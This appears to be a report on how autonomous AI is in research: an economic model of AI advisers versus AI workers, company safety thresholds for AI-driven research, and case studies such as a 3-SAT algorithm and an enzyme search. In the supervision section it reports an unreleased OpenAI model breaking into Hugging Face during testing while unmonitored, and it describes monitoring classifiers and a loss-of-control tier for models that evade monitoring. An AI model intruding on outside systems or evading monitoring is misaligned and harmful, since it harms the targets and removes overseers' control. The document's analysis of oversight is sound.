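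In their model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve, from 0 to 1. Each job brings one problem of unknown difficulty. A worker who gets stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, who spends a fixed amount of time on each request whether or not she knows the answer. Expert time is therefore scarce, and experts do best by leaving routine problems to others.

Ide and Talamàs model AI as adding a large number of agents with identical knowledge. They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so some agents always have no person to work with. If AI can work alone, these agents do so, and renting any agent costs as much as it could earn working alone. If AI can only advise, these agents sit idle, and renting any agent costs nothing.

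The table shows how this affects pay in one of the paper's settings, where people's knowledge is spread evenly, each request for help takes half as long as a job, and the AI can solve 85 percent of problems. Pay of 1 equals the value of one finished job.

| | No AI | AI that only advises | AI that can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can solve nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Person who can solve everything | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

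A beginner needs help with every job, so one AI adviser has time for two beginners, who together finish 1.7 jobs on average. If the adviser is free, each beginner keeps 0.85. If the adviser could have earned 0.85 by working alone, the beginners have to pay that much for it, and each keeps about 0.43.

The effect is reversed for the expert. An AI agent that works alone gets stuck on 15 percent of its jobs, so she can support about 13 agents. Each job brings in 1 and costs 0.85 in rent, which leaves her 2 in total. If AI can only advise, she has to hire people, who have become expensive because they could get free advice from the AI.

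Ide and Talamàs prove that the least knowledgeable people gain most from AI that only advises, while the most knowledgeable gain most from AI that can work alone. They also prove that total output is higher with AI that can work alone, because no computing power sits idle. A weak AI that works alone can lower beginners' pay. If it could solve only 42.5 percent of problems, for example, their pay would fall from 0.36 to about 0.27.

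They use this result to reconcile two sets of evidence. Several studies have found that AI helps the least skilled workers most, but those studies tested AI assistants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, however, job postings fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives, as the model predicts for a weak AI co-worker. The postings are weaker evidence than the studies, since hiring could have changed for other reasons.

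In the model, autonomy bears directly on the headcount claim. An AI agent that can take on jobs is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge, but an AI adviser with that knowledge is not. Taking on jobs is different from working without supervision, however, since the agents on the expert's team still ask her for help.

The model also doesn't explain where jobs come from. People and AI agents only carry them out, so the model is of little help in understanding how research questions are chosen. Ide and Talamàs add that most real AI systems fall between their two extremes, and that the critical question is how many of people's tasks AI can handle autonomously, which is close to asking about task coverage.

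### Where the AI companies draw the line

The leading AI companies each publish a safety policy that sets thresholds for when AI's role in research becomes dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's latest published thresholds for AI research are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 1, it was still applying the existing version to cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The table compares the existing version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

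| Company | Assistance | Replacement | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | None | Could replace all research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
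| Google DeepMind | None | Can fully automate research work | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's lower threshold describes AI as an assistant, but giving every researcher an engineer would require a very large round of hiring. The threshold therefore measures AI's contribution to engineering work as added headcount, relative to what researchers could do in 2024.

Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework in April 2026 (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The February 2025 version defined the replacement threshold as automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. That is less demanding than Anthropic's test, which covers the whole research staff.

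Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, the full automation of entry-level AI research, which its log of policy changes records from March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026 the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It is difficult to judge whether an AI system could replace researchers when nobody has tried replacing them with it.

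The pace test avoids that problem because it measures results. Anthropic defines doubling the rate as making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved by a factor of 9 a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 in one year. In April 2026, the company clarified that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

The two tests can give different results. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, yet in August Claude had not fully automated any of the company's research work. AI could therefore cross the threshold for pace while people still took part in every task. Google DeepMind also allows for this, since it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows rather than from a model alone.

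OpenAI's pace threshold has drawn the sharpest criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold speedup is a much looser threshold than Anthropic's twofold one, that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" or "several months", and that OpenAI judges its own compliance. The complaint about definitions is serious, because two honest people could look at the same year of releases and disagree about whether OpenAI had crossed the threshold.

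### Interns, researchers and supervisors

OpenAI has also set itself two milestones whose names sound like job titles. It says it reached the first, a "research intern", in September 2026. This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to reach the second, an "automated AI researcher", by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

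OpenAI describes its goal as an automated researcher that still works "under human supervision". On this definition, the step from intern to researcher depends on who picks the question and how much of the work one request covers. Similarly, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the core challenge is to automate AI research in a way that keeps people part of the improvement process.

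"Supervision" can mean at least three things: telling the AI what to do, checking its results, and watching for misbehavior. An AI system can do without one and still need the others. In summer 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The model was unsupervised in the third sense, but that did not make it any more of a researcher.

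OpenAI responded by automating part of the supervision. Classifiers now check every token its most capable models produce in certain kinds of training and use, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They increase the computation required by about 20 percent, so the same chips can run about 17 percent less AI labor. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck for AI progress. If he is right, a laboratory may have AI that could work alone but still supervise it closely. The AI's economic effect would then be closer to that of an AI that can only advise.

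OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, explicitly includes autonomy in its highest tier for loss of control. That tier describes a model that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods and can evade monitoring. The tier is about whether people could still direct the model or shut it down, not how much research the model adds.

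### Inventors and authors

Patent offices and journals use a different criterion. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI systems as instruments of human inventors, like laboratory equipment or software. Only a person can be an inventor, and that person must have conceived the complete invention. Nobody could patent an invention in the United States if only an AI system conceived it.

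Journals generally refuse to list AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that chatbots cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. An author must answer for a paper after publication, and a journal can't hold a model accountable if the data turn out to be wrong.

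These rules assign credit and responsibility, so they are a poor guide to economic effects. A technician who runs every session of the nap study and has no part in writing it up would not qualify as an author under the committee's criteria, but she is plainly labor. A company could profit for years from an unpatentable drug formula if it kept it secret. The patent office would have called AI an instrument in 2025 even if AI had been doing 99 percent of the research behind every patent.

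A related objection is that research without people isn't science. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) reports that some experts hold this view because people have traditionally conceived, conducted and evaluated science for human purposes. He would rather have AI check human work than have people check AI's work. That is a reasonable position on what science should be, but it does not bear on whether unsupervised AI would produce usable results. Hosseini also calls such systems both "autonomous" and "tools".

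### Three discoveries

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to carry out a whole machine-learning study, from hypothesis to paper. In 2025 the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper got an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned.

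Nobody edited the paper, which reported that a training technique had failed to help. But people had given the system the workshop's theme and picked the three submissions from a larger batch. Workshops also accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three met its own standard for the main conference. The system had the autonomy to do a study from start to finish, but it would have been little help to a laboratory that needed another researcher.

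Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) is a much stronger case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and computer scientists had widely assumed that the running time of any method must grow exponentially. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

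One could hardly ask for more autonomy than that. People had posed the problem decades earlier and had agreed on what would count as an answer, but that doesn't disqualify the AI system as a researcher. Working on someone else's question is normal in research, as when a mathematician proves somebody else's conjecture.

The skeptic's point does limit what the case implies about other research. A proof has a clear goal and needs no laboratory, and experts can check it without knowing how anyone found it. Most AI research has none of these advantages, so success on 3-SAT is weak evidence that the same model could run a research program.

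The third case shows how hard it can be to establish that an AI system worked autonomously. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his group had found essentially the same thing in unpublished work it had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them.

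Outsiders can't tell how much people steered the agents without the full record of what people told them. The answer matters a great deal for credit, but less than it seems to for the economics. The agents put in about 20,000 hours between them, so even if a biologist spent a week steering them toward promising parts of the data, they still did nearly all of the searching. Steering would change their task from deciding where to look, which is closer to the work of de Prony's first tier, to searching where an expert points, which is closer to the work of his third.

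### How much a person can hand over

A compiler also runs unattended, so autonomy alone can't make something a researcher. The best reply is that systems differ in how large a job a person can hand over to them, and that this size is what matters economically.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of which only a human can do. AI can do the other 90, but only in pieces of a certain length. Each handover takes the researcher two hours, one to write the request and one to check the result.

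| Length of each piece | Handovers | Researcher's hours per project | Gain in projects per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 18 | 46 | 2.2 times |
| 30 hours | 3 | 16 | 6.3 times |
| 90 hours | 1 | 12 | 8.3 times |
| No request or check needed | 0 | 10 | 10 times |

The AI does the same 90 hours of work in every row. Lengthening the pieces from 5 to 30 hours almost triples the researcher's output. Removing supervision altogether, in the last row, produces no special jump, adding only a fifth to the output with 90-hour pieces. By then, the 10 hours of work that only a human can do limit output more than supervision does.

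The result depends on how long checking takes. If checking takes a fifth of the hours handed over, however long the piece, the 5-hour row stays the same but the 90-hour row rises to 29 hours per project, and the gain falls from 8.3 times to 3.4. Long unsupervised work is therefore most valuable where checking is quick, as it is for a formal proof, and less valuable when the subject is an enzyme whose function nobody knows. Hosseini similarly complains that claims about AI's savings often leave out the cost of people who oversee the process and verify the outcome. That cost is still large at OpenAI, where someone had to step in during more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours.

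One weakness of measuring tasks by hours alone is that the FORTRAN compiler and OpenAI's research intern come out about equal. In the 47-statement example, the compiler replaced perhaps three days of hand coding, and the intern handles tasks of "a few days".

The programmer had to give the compiler the whole method, while a request to an AI agent can state a goal without a method. With the compiler, people also had to do everything except the coding. A useful measure of autonomy would therefore be how much of a project, including the decisions, one request can cover.

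METR's time horizon comes closer to this than the companies' thresholds do, because METR tests models on tasks that specify a goal but not the steps to reach it. The critic of OpenAI's red line proposes halting development once the time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. If the time horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, it will reach two working months in late 2027, a few months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

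Completing half of two-month tasks successfully would be a clearer threshold than being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though a less complete one. Models would still fail at the other half, so a laboratory would need a way to find out which results were wrong.
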